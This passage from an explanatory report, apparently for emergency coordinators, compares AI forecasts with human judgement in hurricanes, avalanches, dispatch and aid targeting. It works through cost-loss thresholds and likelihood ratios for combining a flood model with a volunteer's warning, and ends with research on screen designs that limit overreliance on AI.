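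In that season, the human forecasters predicted storm tracks more accurately than almost every model, including the blends of several models that had usually been hardest to beat. The exception was an AI model from Google DeepMind. It was slightly more accurate than the official forecast for Atlantic storms from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and it also did very well in the eastern Pacific from two to five days ahead. Four days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the official forecast showed the storm crossing the west of the island and was off by only 11 nautical miles. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, rates DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa as about equal to the official ones or slightly better.

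The National Weather Service says the center began using the new AI models as guidance during the 2025 season, so some official forecasts already combined human judgement with AI output. That means nobody can tell from the scores how the forecasters would have done without the AI.

DeepMind's model has since predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), from the Miami television station Local 10, reports figures compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. Up to 6 September 2026, the model's average track error five days ahead was as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's. The figures cover only part of a season, and a few unusual storms could still change them.

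On wind speed, however, DeepMind only matched the forecasters in the same period, and the best results came from a weighted blend that corrects each model for its past biases. An AI model from the European Centre, whose conventional physics-based model is among the world's best, did worse. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes the AI model's 2025 track forecasts as better than the conventional model's, but its intensity forecasts as showing basically no skill. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to about a third in tests on the previous year's storms, but it does not yet cover the sets of multiple forecasts that professionals prefer.

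Human forecasters also did better than the models in 2025 at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm strengthens sharply within about a day. This can force people to evacuate when they had planned to stay. The models probably do worse here because they have less useful data to learn from. Decades of global weather records give a good picture of the broad winds that steer a hurricane, but sudden strengthening is rarer and depends on small features near the storm's core, which coarse data blur. A coordinator who hears that AI now beats the forecasters should ask which part of the forecast the claim covers.

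Average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one run to the next. In early September 2026, Hurricane Lowell passed close to Hawaii's westernmost islands after its predicted track had moved well to the east. DeepMind had the lowest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped between runs, while the official forecast moved east gradually. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The center deliberately gives up a little accuracy for consistency, because a county can't begin an evacuation at noon, call it off at six and begin again at midnight. Cangialosi and colleagues treat consistency as something to measure alongside error.

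### Avalanche danger in Switzerland

Swiss avalanche forecasters are more like local responders, since they combine weather data with reports from observers who have been out on the snow. They rate the danger in each region on a five-step scale. In a 2022 study, Cristina Pérez-Guillén and colleagues trained random forests, a kind of machine-learning model, to choose the danger level for dry snow, using more than twenty years of weather-station readings and simulations of snow layers.

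The models chose the right danger level 72–78% of the time, depending on the version and the test data. Human forecasts agree with trained observers' assessments on the day at a similar rate, about 76%. The comparison is not entirely independent, though. Nobody can measure a danger level directly, so the researchers had to train the models largely on levels that human forecasters had chosen. Models trained this way tend to reproduce the forecasters' errors.

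In a study published in 2025, Frank Techel and colleagues tested three model-driven avalanche forecasts and the human forecast against avalanches that occurred over two winters, and against places and days without any. People and models were about equally good at telling dangerous conditions from safer ones. The researchers did not examine how well either predicted particular avalanches, so the result applies to regions rather than individual slopes. A mountain guide who distrusts one gully may have information that neither kind of forecast contains.

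The model and the forecaster can score equally well and still make different mistakes. If the model's rating is "considerable" on a morning when the forecaster would have chosen "moderate", their track records are no reason to prefer either rating, and the forecaster would probably do best to have someone look at the snow.

### Villagers and a formula in Indonesia

An experiment in Indonesia tested knowledge of people, which none of these comparisons did, though it concerned ordinary poverty and not a disaster. Alatas and colleagues (2012) compared ways of choosing which households in 640 villages should receive a small cash payment. In one group of villages, officials used a formula that predicted each household's spending from things they could easily check, such as the house and its contents. In another, villagers met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. A third group combined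 the two methods. Statisticians had fitted the formula's weights to survey data, so it had learned from data in a simple sense, but it was far from a modern AI system.

The researchers had separately surveyed what households spent. Measured against a poverty line of about two dollars per person a day, the formula misclassified roughly 30% of households and the villagers about 33%. That three-point difference was too small to have much effect on poverty in a typical aid programme. Combining the methods was no more accurate than using the formula alone.

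The researchers tested whether favouritism explained the villagers' extra errors by inviting only local leaders to some of the meetings, chosen at random. They found no sign that leaders had steered the money to their friends. Villagers seemed instead to have a different idea of poverty from the one used in the survey. They considered how well a household could support itself as well as what it spent. People were also more satisfied with the lists from the meetings.

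The formula therefore did better than the villagers on the measure it was designed to predict, but it would have done worse on their own measure. More data would not settle which measure is right. After a flood, an official with a list of damaged houses and a community leader with a list of families in trouble may disagree for the same reason. Before checking whether the leader has made mistakes, the official should find out whether they are trying to help the same people.

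### Whether people and AI do better together

Many agencies hope to avoid choosing between people and models by having a person review the model's output. The standard evidence on this is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed gains.

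In experiments that combined human and AI judgment, the combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone, presumably because people overrode it at the wrong times. Most of these experiments used older systems, and few resembled work in an operations centre, so the averages are now mainly of historical interest.

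The Swedish trial is a newer test under real conditions, and its results fit the old pattern. Dispatchers alone scored 62.5%, dispatchers with the model 68.3%, and the model alone an estimated 72.2%. Spangler and colleagues also calculated the effect of keeping the dispatcher's choice when the model had low confidence and using the model's choice when it had high confidence. This would have scored 71.8%, about the same as always following the model. In practice, dispatchers followed 81.7% of high-confidence recommendations and 80.3% of low-confidence ones, although the high-confidence ones were right considerably more often.

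Hurricane forecasting shows that people working with models can compete with models alone when the people are very good. The official forecasts of 2025 drew on every available model and beat nearly all of them. The forecasters make a prediction every six hours and soon learn how wrong it was, and this kind of practice builds sound intuition. Even so, the latest track figures suggest that they might now do better by giving more weight to one model.

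Human review seems to add most when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. In the dispatch studies, the person and the model mostly worked from the same call, and the Swedish dispatchers had already removed the cases where outside facts mattered. The case for deferring to a model is strong under those conditions, but much weaker when a volunteer has just seen a tree across the culvert. No trial has compared an AI flood or fire model with residents' warnings over many nights in the places where they live. Domfeh and Dancy found a similar gap in their review and called for rigorous testing in real-world conditions.

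The table lists the comparisons with checked outcomes. The reasons in the last column are partly inference.

| Task | Who did better | Margin | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising cardiac arrest in emergency calls, Copenhagen | Model at catching arrests, dispatchers at avoiding false alarms | Hit rate 85.0% against 77.5%; true alerts 17.8% against 55.8% | The model raised an alert on weaker suspicion |
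| Choosing the sickest of several waiting patients, Sweden | Model | 72.2% (estimated) against 62.5% for dispatchers alone and 68.3% for both together | Same information on both sides; cases that turned on outside facts left out |
| Recognising stroke in helpline calls, Copenhagen | Model | Hit rate 63.0% against 52.7%, with fewer false alarms | Call-takers seldom meet a stroke; the model also picked up their own cues |
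| Predicting a hurricane's track | Nearly even in 2025, model ahead in 2026 | Slight at 12–72 hours in the Atlantic in 2025; up to 30% lower error at five days in 2026 | Long, detailed records of the winds that steer storms |
| Predicting rapid intensification, 2025 | Forecasters | Better detection than the models | Rare events that depend on small features |
| Setting regional avalanche danger, Switzerland | Neither | 72–78% for models, about 76% for forecasters | The models learned largely from forecasters' own ratings |
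| Choosing poor households for aid, Indonesia | Formula on measured spending, villagers on satisfaction | About 30% errors against 33% | The two sides defined poverty differently |

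## How to weigh a model against a local report

Those track records cover hundreds of calls and storms, but the coordinator has to make one decision about one creek, at nine in the evening, with a "safe" rating on the screen and the volunteer on the phone. She can start by naming the two actions in dispute and the time by which she must choose. Next, she can find out what information the model and the volunteer each have that the other lacks, and use both to estimate the chance of a flood. She can then weigh that chance against the harm each possible mistake would cause, and either evacuate, send someone to check or take a step she can undo.

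A dispute can narrow once people name the actions they are considering. Nobody can establish tonight whether the flood model is good, but the coordinator can decide whether to wake forty households by half past nine. If the volunteer only wants the lane closed to traffic, there may be nothing to argue about.

### How likely a flood has to be

In an invented version of the night, the model behind the "safe" rating gives a 5% chance that water will cover the road by morning. Whether 5% is high enough to act on depends on two costs. C is the cost of evacuating, and L is the loss that evacuating prevents if the flood comes. A coordinator who evacuates pays C whatever the creek does. One who doesn't evacuate loses nothing on a dry night and L in a flood, which averages out at the probability p times L. Evacuating is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, or

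act if p > C ÷ L

This is the cost–loss rule, and C ÷ L is the action threshold. If evacuating costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 10, the threshold is 10%. At a 5% probability, the expected loss from not evacuating is 0.5 units, which is less than the cost of evacuating, so without the phone call the coordinator would be right not to evacuate.

*GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, credits the rule to work published in 1952 and 1977 and uses it to measure how useful the model's forecasts are to people with different thresholds. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) does the same for a model that predicts extreme rain up to six hours ahead. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no more useful than the long-run frequency of heavy rain scores 0, and a harmful one scores below 0. A county could ask a vendor for the score at the county's own threshold, since a model that is useful to people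 who act at 50% may be of little use to a county that acts at 10%.

Many people find it easier to compare mistakes than to estimate what an evacuation costs. In *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. A needless evacuation of the creek costs 1 unit and a missed flood costs 9 more than evacuating would have, so the threshold is again 10%, or 1 ÷ (1 + 9). A county that adopts this threshold treats one missed flood as equal to nine needless evacuations. For a fictitious riverside town, the paper sets thresholds of 50% for a moderate flood, 25% for a severe one and 20% for an extreme one, because misses cost more as the water gets higher.

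Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, calculated a threshold for evacuating the slopes of Vesuvius. They put the cost of a three-month evacuation at about €8,000 a person. They based the value of saving a life on the authorities' offer of €30,000 to any family that would move out of the most dangerous zone. That is roughly €8,600 a person to avoid a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, which implies a value of at least €800,000 a life. Evacuating someone therefore costs about 1% of that value. If one evacuee in ten would owe their life to the evacuation, the threshold is 1% ÷ 10%, or 10%. Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, had already proposed stating the criterion in terms of that share of evacuees.

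Marzocchi and Woo also noticed that volcanologists in exercises tended to wait until an eruption was reasonably likely before calling for an evacuation. Waiting protects a scientist from blame for a false alarm, but even a 5% chance of a deadly flow of hot gas and ash might be intolerable to a resident.

### What the phone call adds

The coordinator now has to combine the model's 5% with the volunteer's warning. Suppose that, according to a log of her calls, the volunteer warned of a flood on 6 of the 10 nights when the road flooded, a hit rate of 60%, and on 100 of the 1,000 wet nights when it didn't, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Her warning is therefore six times as likely when a flood is coming as when one isn't, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 6.

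To update a probability with a likelihood ratio, the coordinator turns the probability into odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 6 to 19, which is 6 chances in 25, or 24%. Counting nights gives the same answer. Out of 200 nights on which the model gives a 5% chance, the road floods on 10, and the volunteer warns before 6 of those floods. The road stays dry on the other 190 nights, and she warns on 19 of them. In total she warns on 25 nights, and the road floods on 6 of them.

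Since 24% is above the 10% threshold, the coordinator should evacuate the residents. She should expect about three in four evacuations on evidence like this to prove unnecessary, and it would be wise to tell the residents this.

Neither source alone would have justified evacuating. The road floods on about one wet night in a hundred, so the volunteer's warning alone would have raised the chance of a flood only to about 6%. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that a second source can be worth far more combined with the first than alone. In their medical example, the disease is so rare that neither the doctor's observations nor the AI's prediction could justify treatment without the other.

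Flood agencies often report a false-alarm *ratio*, which *Socio-meteorology* (2021) defines as the share of warnings that were false. The likelihood ratio should be calculated with the false-alarm *rate*, which is the share of non-flood cases in which a warning was given. The volunteer's false-alarm ratio is 100 of 106, or 94%. Someone who divided her 60% hit rate by 94% would get a likelihood ratio of 0.64 and wrongly conclude that her warning made a flood less likely.

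The other mistake is to use the model's figure without knowing how reliable it is, which *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) calls taking a forecast "at face value". If the road has flooded 10% of the times the model gave a 5% chance of flooding, the coordinator should start from 10%.

### When both have read the same gauge

Suppose the volunteer tells the coordinator that she is worried because she has been watching the county's river gauge on her phone. The model already used that gauge to reach its 5%. Her call is largely based on the same evidence, so multiplying by 6 would count the gauge twice.

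The coordinator needs the ratio for nights when the gauge looked as it does tonight. On such nights the volunteer might warn before 60% of floods but also on 40% of the nights that stay dry, because the gauge reading worries her whether or not a flood follows. That gives a ratio of only 1.5. Odds of 1 to 19 become 1.5 to 19, a probability of about 7%, and the coordinator should not evacuate on that evidence.

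| The model gives | The volunteer | Likelihood ratio | Combined chance | At a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Warns, from what she has seen at the creek | 6 | 24% | Evacuate |
| 5% | Warns, mostly from the same gauge as the model | 1.5 | 7% | Do not evacuate |
| 40% | Has looked and sees no danger | 0.44 | 23% | Evacuate |

People readily count the same evidence twice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but on average their diagnoses improved only when they saw the history, not when they saw the AI's predictions. Confident predictions helped, and uncertain ones made the diagnoses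 worse. The pattern of errors suggested that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

The "correct" diagnosis in that experiment was the combined opinion of five senior radiologists, and the AI was an older image classifier. A newer classifier might be more accurate, but greater accuracy would not stop people from counting the same X-ray twice.

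Amin and colleagues worked out in theory how much it harms decisions to ignore the overlap in evidence between two sources. If the sources share little evidence, someone who ignores the overlap still gains from consulting both. With more overlap, a weak AI can leave them worse off than having no AI. If nearly all the evidence is shared, they do best to rely only on the better source.

The coordinator should ask the volunteer, "What have you seen or heard that isn't on the gauge?" If the volunteer mentions the sound of the water at the culvert, a ratio near 6 is reasonable. If she mentions only the gauge, the ratio should be close to 1. Whether the exact figure is 1.5 or 1.8 matters little, because raising the probability of a flood from 5% to the 10% threshold takes a ratio of about 2.1. The coordinator only has to judge whether the warning is at least twice as likely before a flood as on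 a dry night that looks like this one.

### When the model raises the alarm

On another night the model gives a 40% chance of a flood, but the volunteer has just walked down to the creek and says it looks fine. She fails to warn before 40% of floods and on 90% of dry nights, so her reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 40 ÷ 90, or about 0.44. This lowers the odds of a flood from 40:60 to about 18:60, a probability of 23%, at which the coordinator should still evacuate.

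The volunteer's reassurance moves the odds less than her warning did, because she misses four floods in ten. She would need a hit rate of about 85%, with the same false-alarm rate, for her reassurance to lower the probability of a flood from 40% to the threshold. The threshold also favours evacuating, because the county considers a missed flood much worse than an unnecessary evacuation.

This calculation applies only if she has looked at the creek. If she is asleep or out of town, her silence is not evidence about the creek, and the coordinator should keep the 40% figure.

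### Whether to check first

At 24% the coordinator could evacuate at once, or send a deputy to the culvert and wait for his report. Suppose first that the deputy is always right. Evacuating now costs 1 unit. If she waits, there is a 76% chance that he finds no danger and she pays nothing. There is a 24% chance that he confirms the flood, and then she pays for the evacuation and also loses whatever the delay has forfeited. If that is a fraction f of the 10 units, waiting costs on average

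0.24 × (1 + 10f)

This is less than 1 when f is below about 0.32, so the check is worth making if the delay would make less than about 32% of the preventable loss unavoidable. If every household counts equally, the coordinator can drive to the culvert first as long as the delay would trap no more than 12 of the forty households. If it would trap 15, she should start knocking on doors instead.

A real deputy makes mistakes. If he misses one flood in ten and reports danger on one dry night in twenty, the limit falls from 32% to about 23%, or nine households. The decision also has to account for the danger he would face on a flooding road.

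A check is easier to justify when the coordinator would otherwise do nothing. If the chance of flooding is 7%, she will leave people in bed unless she learns more, so even a late confirmation would help. A perfect check then reduces the expected loss unless the delay loses more than 90% of the benefit. However, the expected gain is also smaller when flooding is less likely, and it may not justify the trip.

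With only one deputy, she has to choose what to check. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied a similar problem in peer review, where a language model scores ten aspects of a scientific paper and human reviewers have time to check only some of them. The best aspects to check were those that affected the overall verdict and where the AI's score did not already predict the reviewer's judgment. The size of the disagreement between reviewer and AI was a poor guide. Checking the best three aspects worked about as well as checking all ten. The researchers used old reviews that they had converted into scores, and flooding is very different from peer review, but the principle carries over. The deputy should go to the culvert, which the model has no data on, even if the volunteer and the model differ more about the rainfall.

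The coordinator can also act in stages. Marzocchi and Woo point out that a probability too low to justify an evacuation can still justify cheaper steps, such as putting the emergency services on alert or requisitioning transport. Each step has its own C and L. Suppose that sending a bus to the settlement and waking the few households that need longest to get ready would cost 0.1 units and prevent a loss of 2. The threshold for this step is 5%, so it makes sense even at a probability of 7%.

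Preparation also shortens the evacuation, which lets the coordinator decide later and with better information. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* argues that officials need an estimate of what waiting for the next forecast is worth. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, estimated this from US hurricane forecasts from 2014 to 2018. In some regions where officials must decide two or three days ahead, each six-hour reduction in the time they need can lower the false-alarm rate by more than 10%. The money saved may be modest. *A dynamic decision model applied to hurricane landfall* calculated that planning for improved forecasts would save up to 8% in illustrative cases at Norfolk and Galveston, compared with deciding afresh each time. A creek flood leaves hours at most to decide, and its forecasts may not improve as steadily as a hurricane's.

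### The broken leg

Some facts make most of this arithmetic unnecessary. In the standard example, given by the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should put his chance of going near zero, however accurate the table has been on other Fridays.

A broken leg is a fact with an extreme likelihood ratio. Suppose the volunteer reports that water is already running over the low end of the lane and rising. If she would see that at this hour on nine out of ten flood nights but only one in a thousand dry nights, the likelihood ratio is 900, and her report raises the model's 5% chance of flooding to 98%. The tree across the culvert is weaker evidence. It makes flooding more likely, but the creek still has to rise far enough for the blockage to matter.

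Meehl argued in his book that simple statistical rules predict at least as well as trained clinicians, and later research has mostly supported him. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) summarises two reviews of studies comparing them. In the first, which covered 136 predictions, the statistical method was clearly better in 46%, the two were close in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In the second, which covered 48 predictions, the results favoured the statistical method in 52% and the clinicians in 10%.

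Recht thinks these results follow almost automatically from the rules of the contest. Both sides get the same data, there are only a few possible outcomes, and the score is an average over many cases. If the future resembles the past, the best way to get a good average is to count what happened in similar cases, as the statistical rule does. A clinician who spots a rare broken leg hardly changes the average. Recht's argument supports the volunteer in one respect, because she and the model do not have the same data. But the county still has to judge her warnings by their record over many nights, so Meehl's point still applies.

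The more serious worry is that people see exceptions too often. Every storm is unusual in some way, and a person who dislikes the model's answer can usually find a reason why this one is an exception. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in ways that make outcomes worse. Swedish dispatchers also made results worse overall when they overruled their model.

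*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) provides evidence on the other side. It studied staff on a child-maltreatment hotline who saw a risk score for each call. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Laboratory results on forecasting are mixed too. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which business students made good use of correct rumours and quickly spotted false ones, but it cites other work in which people used extra information poorly and did not learn to give it more weight.

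People seem able to spot some of a model's errors, but nobody should assume that a given person does so reliably. Meehl's answer was to turn hunches into definite predictions and record how often they come true. A coordinator without such a record can ask how many wet nights a year produce a report like tonight's. If the volunteer reports something "never seen before" on one wet night in three, the ratio for such reports is probably close to 1.

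### Would anyone really do this?

Experienced responders do not think in ratios. The fire officers Gary Klein studied seldom even compared options, and an officer on a roof that feels wrong should get his crew off it without estimating anything. But a coordinator in an operations centre cannot rely on recognising the scene, because she has only two second-hand accounts of it.

Her intuition may also be a poor guide to how much weight each account deserves. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) reports that Balakrishnan and colleagues found people relied too much on an algorithm when their own knowledge was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), people gave the AI too little weight mainly because they overrated their own evidence. Arithmetic could correct such habits, but it might not help a tired person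 at night. The radiologists could see the AI's probabilities and still combined them badly. A county that wants to use the method should do most of the calculations in the dry season.

A better objection is that the numbers are guesses. The volunteer's hit rate comes from only ten floods, and with 6 out of 10 her true rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 85%. Her likelihood ratio would then be between 3 and 8.5, and the chance of a flood between about 14% and 31%. That whole range is above the 10% threshold, so the uncertainty does not change the decision. When she relied on the gauge, the chance was 7%, and a slightly different guess could push it over the threshold. Arithmetic cannot settle a case that close, so it is sensible to check further or take a small preparatory step.

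The guess about costs can matter more than the guess about the volunteer. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) found that its warnings depended heavily on the assumed costs, and cautioned against using its threshold elsewhere. The threshold for evacuating at the creek depends on such assumptions too. Suppose a night in the school gymnasium costs each resident €200, and a life is worth the €800,000 that Marzocchi and Woo used. A threshold of 10% then implies that evacuation would save one resident in 400 if the flood came. If it would save one in 100, the threshold would fall to 2.5%, and the model's 5% would have been enough to evacuate before the volunteer's report.

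A single threshold also doesn't account for evacuation being harder on some people than others. Marzocchi and Woo note that visitors can go home after a false alarm, while residents may lose months of income. On the creek, one family may have a car and a grandmother to stay with up the hill. Another may include a man who would lose a shift's pay, or someone so frail that moving her at night is itself dangerous. The coordinator could reasonably advise these households to leave at different probabilities.

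She could also offer transport or a payment for lost wages to those who find it hardest to leave. Marzocchi and Woo observe that such help lowers the threshold, because evacuating then costs people less. The rule still cannot determine how much one household should bear for another's safety. Residents and elected officials have to decide that, preferably before the wet season.

Finally, the coordinator has little time. The longer she deliberates or waits for the deputy, the less loss an evacuation can prevent. If the road will flood in an hour and clearing the settlement takes fifty minutes, she has ten minutes for everything else. When she can't estimate anything in the time left, she should prefer the action she can reverse. Here that means evacuating before the road floods and people can no longer get out, since she can send them home at half past ten if the creek drops.

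### A version for two minutes

A county can work out the combined probabilities in advance and print them on a card. In this table, a strong warning has a likelihood ratio of 6, a fair one 3 and a weak one 1.5. Reassurance from someone who has gone to look, as the volunteer did, has a ratio of 0.44.

| The model gives | Reassurance | Weak warning | Fair warning | Strong warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
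| 2% | 1% | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| 5% | 2% | 7% | 14% | 24% |
| 10% | 5% | 14% | 25% | 40% |
| 20% | 10% | 27% | 43% | 60% |
| 40% | 23% | 50% | 67% | 80% |

The card should also list the threshold, so that nobody has to decide how to value a life during an emergency. The coordinator then only needs to ask a few questions and keep track of the time.

1. What are the two actions, and when will it be too late to choose?
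2. Ask the caller: "What can you see or hear that isn't on the gauge?" If the answer all but settles the matter, such as water already rising over the road, act on it.
3. Ask: "How often have you seen it like this, and what happened next?" Call the warning strong if it comes from the creek itself and such signs have usually meant trouble. Call it weak if it rests on the gauge or the forecast.
4. Find the combined chance on the card and compare it with the threshold.
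5. If it is well above, evacuate. If it is close, send someone to look, get the bus moving and set a time at which the evacuation starts unless the report is reassuring.

Some counties will have a standing rule on whose judgement prevails, and the coordinator must follow it. If her county has no such rule, then on the night of the 5% forecast she hears about the sound at the culvert, finds 24% on the card and calls the sheriff.

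## How software should show the disagreement

In the creek case, the coordinator has a rating on one screen, a phone in her hand and a printed card. Software could show the model's forecast and the volunteer's warning together, with the evidence for each and the time left. But screen layout also affects how readily people accept wrong advice, and some features meant to help have made them more likely to accept it.

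Most of the relevant experiments took place online or in laboratories. Participants usually weighed AI advice against their own judgement, whereas the coordinator has to weigh it against another person's report. The results can guide design, but they can't show that a given screen would work in an operations centre.

### Recording the local report first

If the duty officer who answers the volunteer's call already has "safe" on his screen, he might ask fewer questions, or type "resident worried about creek" even though she said the water at the culvert was louder than she had heard it in years. The software could reduce this risk by showing the rating only after he fills in a short form with what she has seen or heard, when, and what she expects to happen.

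*First Impressions* (2026) tested whether the order in which shoppers saw customer reviews and an AI summary affected their opinions. The summary had more influence when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. If emergency staff behave the same way, showing the volunteer's report first would reduce the influence of the AI's rating without reducing that of the report.

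A stricter approach makes people think before they can accept the advice, for example by withholding the AI's answer until they commit to their own or by making them wait for it. Buçinca and Malaya (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three of these "cognitive forcing" designs with two ordinary displays of advice and explanations, and with no AI. The 199 participants accepted wrong advice significantly less often with the forcing designs than with the ordinary displays. People who like effortful thinking benefited most.

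Later work casts some doubt on that result. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the forcing designs also made people less willing to follow correct advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

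Committing to an answer first also doesn't protect people from the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimates from tissue images and later estimated again with AI advice. On average they moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, and the advice influenced them more under time pressure.

Recording the volunteer's report first is still worth doing, mainly because it preserves what she said before anyone knew what the model predicted. It is harder to keep the prediction from influencing the coordinator. She has probably been able to see the "safe" rating since the afternoon, so no form can let her judge the evidence without already knowing it.

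### Two assessments or one score

If software merged the forecast and the warning into a single figure, such as the 24% on the coordinator's card, the coordinator could read it quickly but couldn't tell whether the volunteer had been to the creek or had only checked the gauge that the model uses. So if the deputy then reported that the culvert was clear, the coordinator wouldn't know which part of the 24% to revise.

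This is a good reason to keep both assessments visible, but showing both has less experimental support than one might expect. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw an overall verdict from an AI model. Half also saw two separate verdicts, one based on photographs of the car and one on its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

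People who saw the separate verdicts followed correct advice more often (74.7% vs. 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% vs. 41.9%). Their overall accuracy was about two percentage points higher, which may have been due to chance. When the photographs and the specifications agreed, participants treated this as confirmation, although in this experiment agreement was not evidence that the advice was correct. Seeing the two conflict did not change participants' decisions.

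If a vendor splits a flood forecast into a rainfall part and a river part, a coordinator who sees them agree might therefore trust the forecast more than she should, since both parts could depend on the same wrong rainfall prediction. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the parts only when they conflict, explaining the conflict, and stating what it implies about the system's reliability, but they have not tested these suggestions. The separate verdicts in their experiment came from one AI model, so the results do not show how people would respond to a volunteer who disagrees with a model.

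### When two AI systems agree

An operations centre may have more than one AI tool, and agreement between them can be useful or misleading. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Each team gave its own answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, with confidence scores and explanations, before choosing a final answer. The study recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

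| Answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI answers, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AI answers, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams combined the sources very well overall but did badly in one situation, when their first answer was wrong and one AI gave the same answer while the other gave the right one. In these conflicts, they failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% across all cases in which they were wrong and could have used the AI's help. Teams that had been confident of their first answer failed in 81% of these conflicts.

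The 64.5% comes from only 31 cases, 20 of which were failures. The paper lists 998 cases in which the team started out wrong and 666 in which it started out right, which add up to more than the total of 1,440, so the small percentages are approximate. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, but newer models would not stop people from welcoming a second opinion that matches their own.

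In the creek case, the coordinator might privately doubt the volunteer, then see "safe" from the flood model and "low risk" from a language model that was given the flood model's output. She would appear to have three assessments against the volunteer's one. The screen should therefore show which tools share inputs, and count two tools that use the same forecast as one source.

### Reasons that can be checked

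Explaining AI advice often increases misplaced trust instead of reducing it. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues tested AI advice on three sets of tasks at which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised accuracy slightly, mostly because people followed the advice more often and the advice was usually right. Even the participants who saw both explanations and separate verdicts were right only 66.9% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI.

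*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reported better results with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. People agreed with correct advice 89.2% of the time when they saw explanations written by a language model, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the answer. The explanations also helped them recover from wrong advice more often, though still less than half the time (47.5%, compared with 27.5%).

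The LSAT may have been a favourable case because the page has everything needed to check an explanation. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A coordinator can't check a flood forecast in her head, but she can check the facts behind it, such as the latest gauge reading or whether the model has any data on the culvert. The screen should give these facts as its reasons.

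The trivia teams showed how easily a fluent explanation can attract trust. Teams more often succeeded in abandoning a wrong answer when explanations cited specific clues from the question. But quotation marks predicted which explanation a team would choose about 70% of the time, even though they were a weak sign that the answer was right. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew users' eyes and several users said they valued them, but the explanations did not significantly change users' acceptance of the advice or their confidence. Asking staff whether they like the explanations is therefore a poor way to test a screen.

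### What the model has no data on

Missing data can look like a sign of safety, as it did when One Concern's map of Seattle showed a Costco in grey. A screen can prevent this by labelling missing data in words. For the creek, it might show that the model uses a rain forecast issued at 6 p.m. and a gauge reading from 8.45 p.m., and has no data on the culvert. The volunteer's report needs a time label too, because what she heard at 8.55 p.m. may no longer be true by 10 p.m.

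*Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, includes tracking where data came from and handling missing or degraded data among the technologies that could help emergency managers use AI. However, there seems to be no experiment on whether showing the age of data or the gaps in it changes decisions during an emergency.

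Professional practice supports showing both the date and the source of information. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, collected 56 situation reports that humanitarian agencies issued after Cyclone Idai struck southern Africa in 2019. The reports contained 395 phrases stating what date the information applied to and 413 attributing it to a source, or about seven of each per report. People who write for responders evidently think readers need to know both.

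### Stating uncertainty

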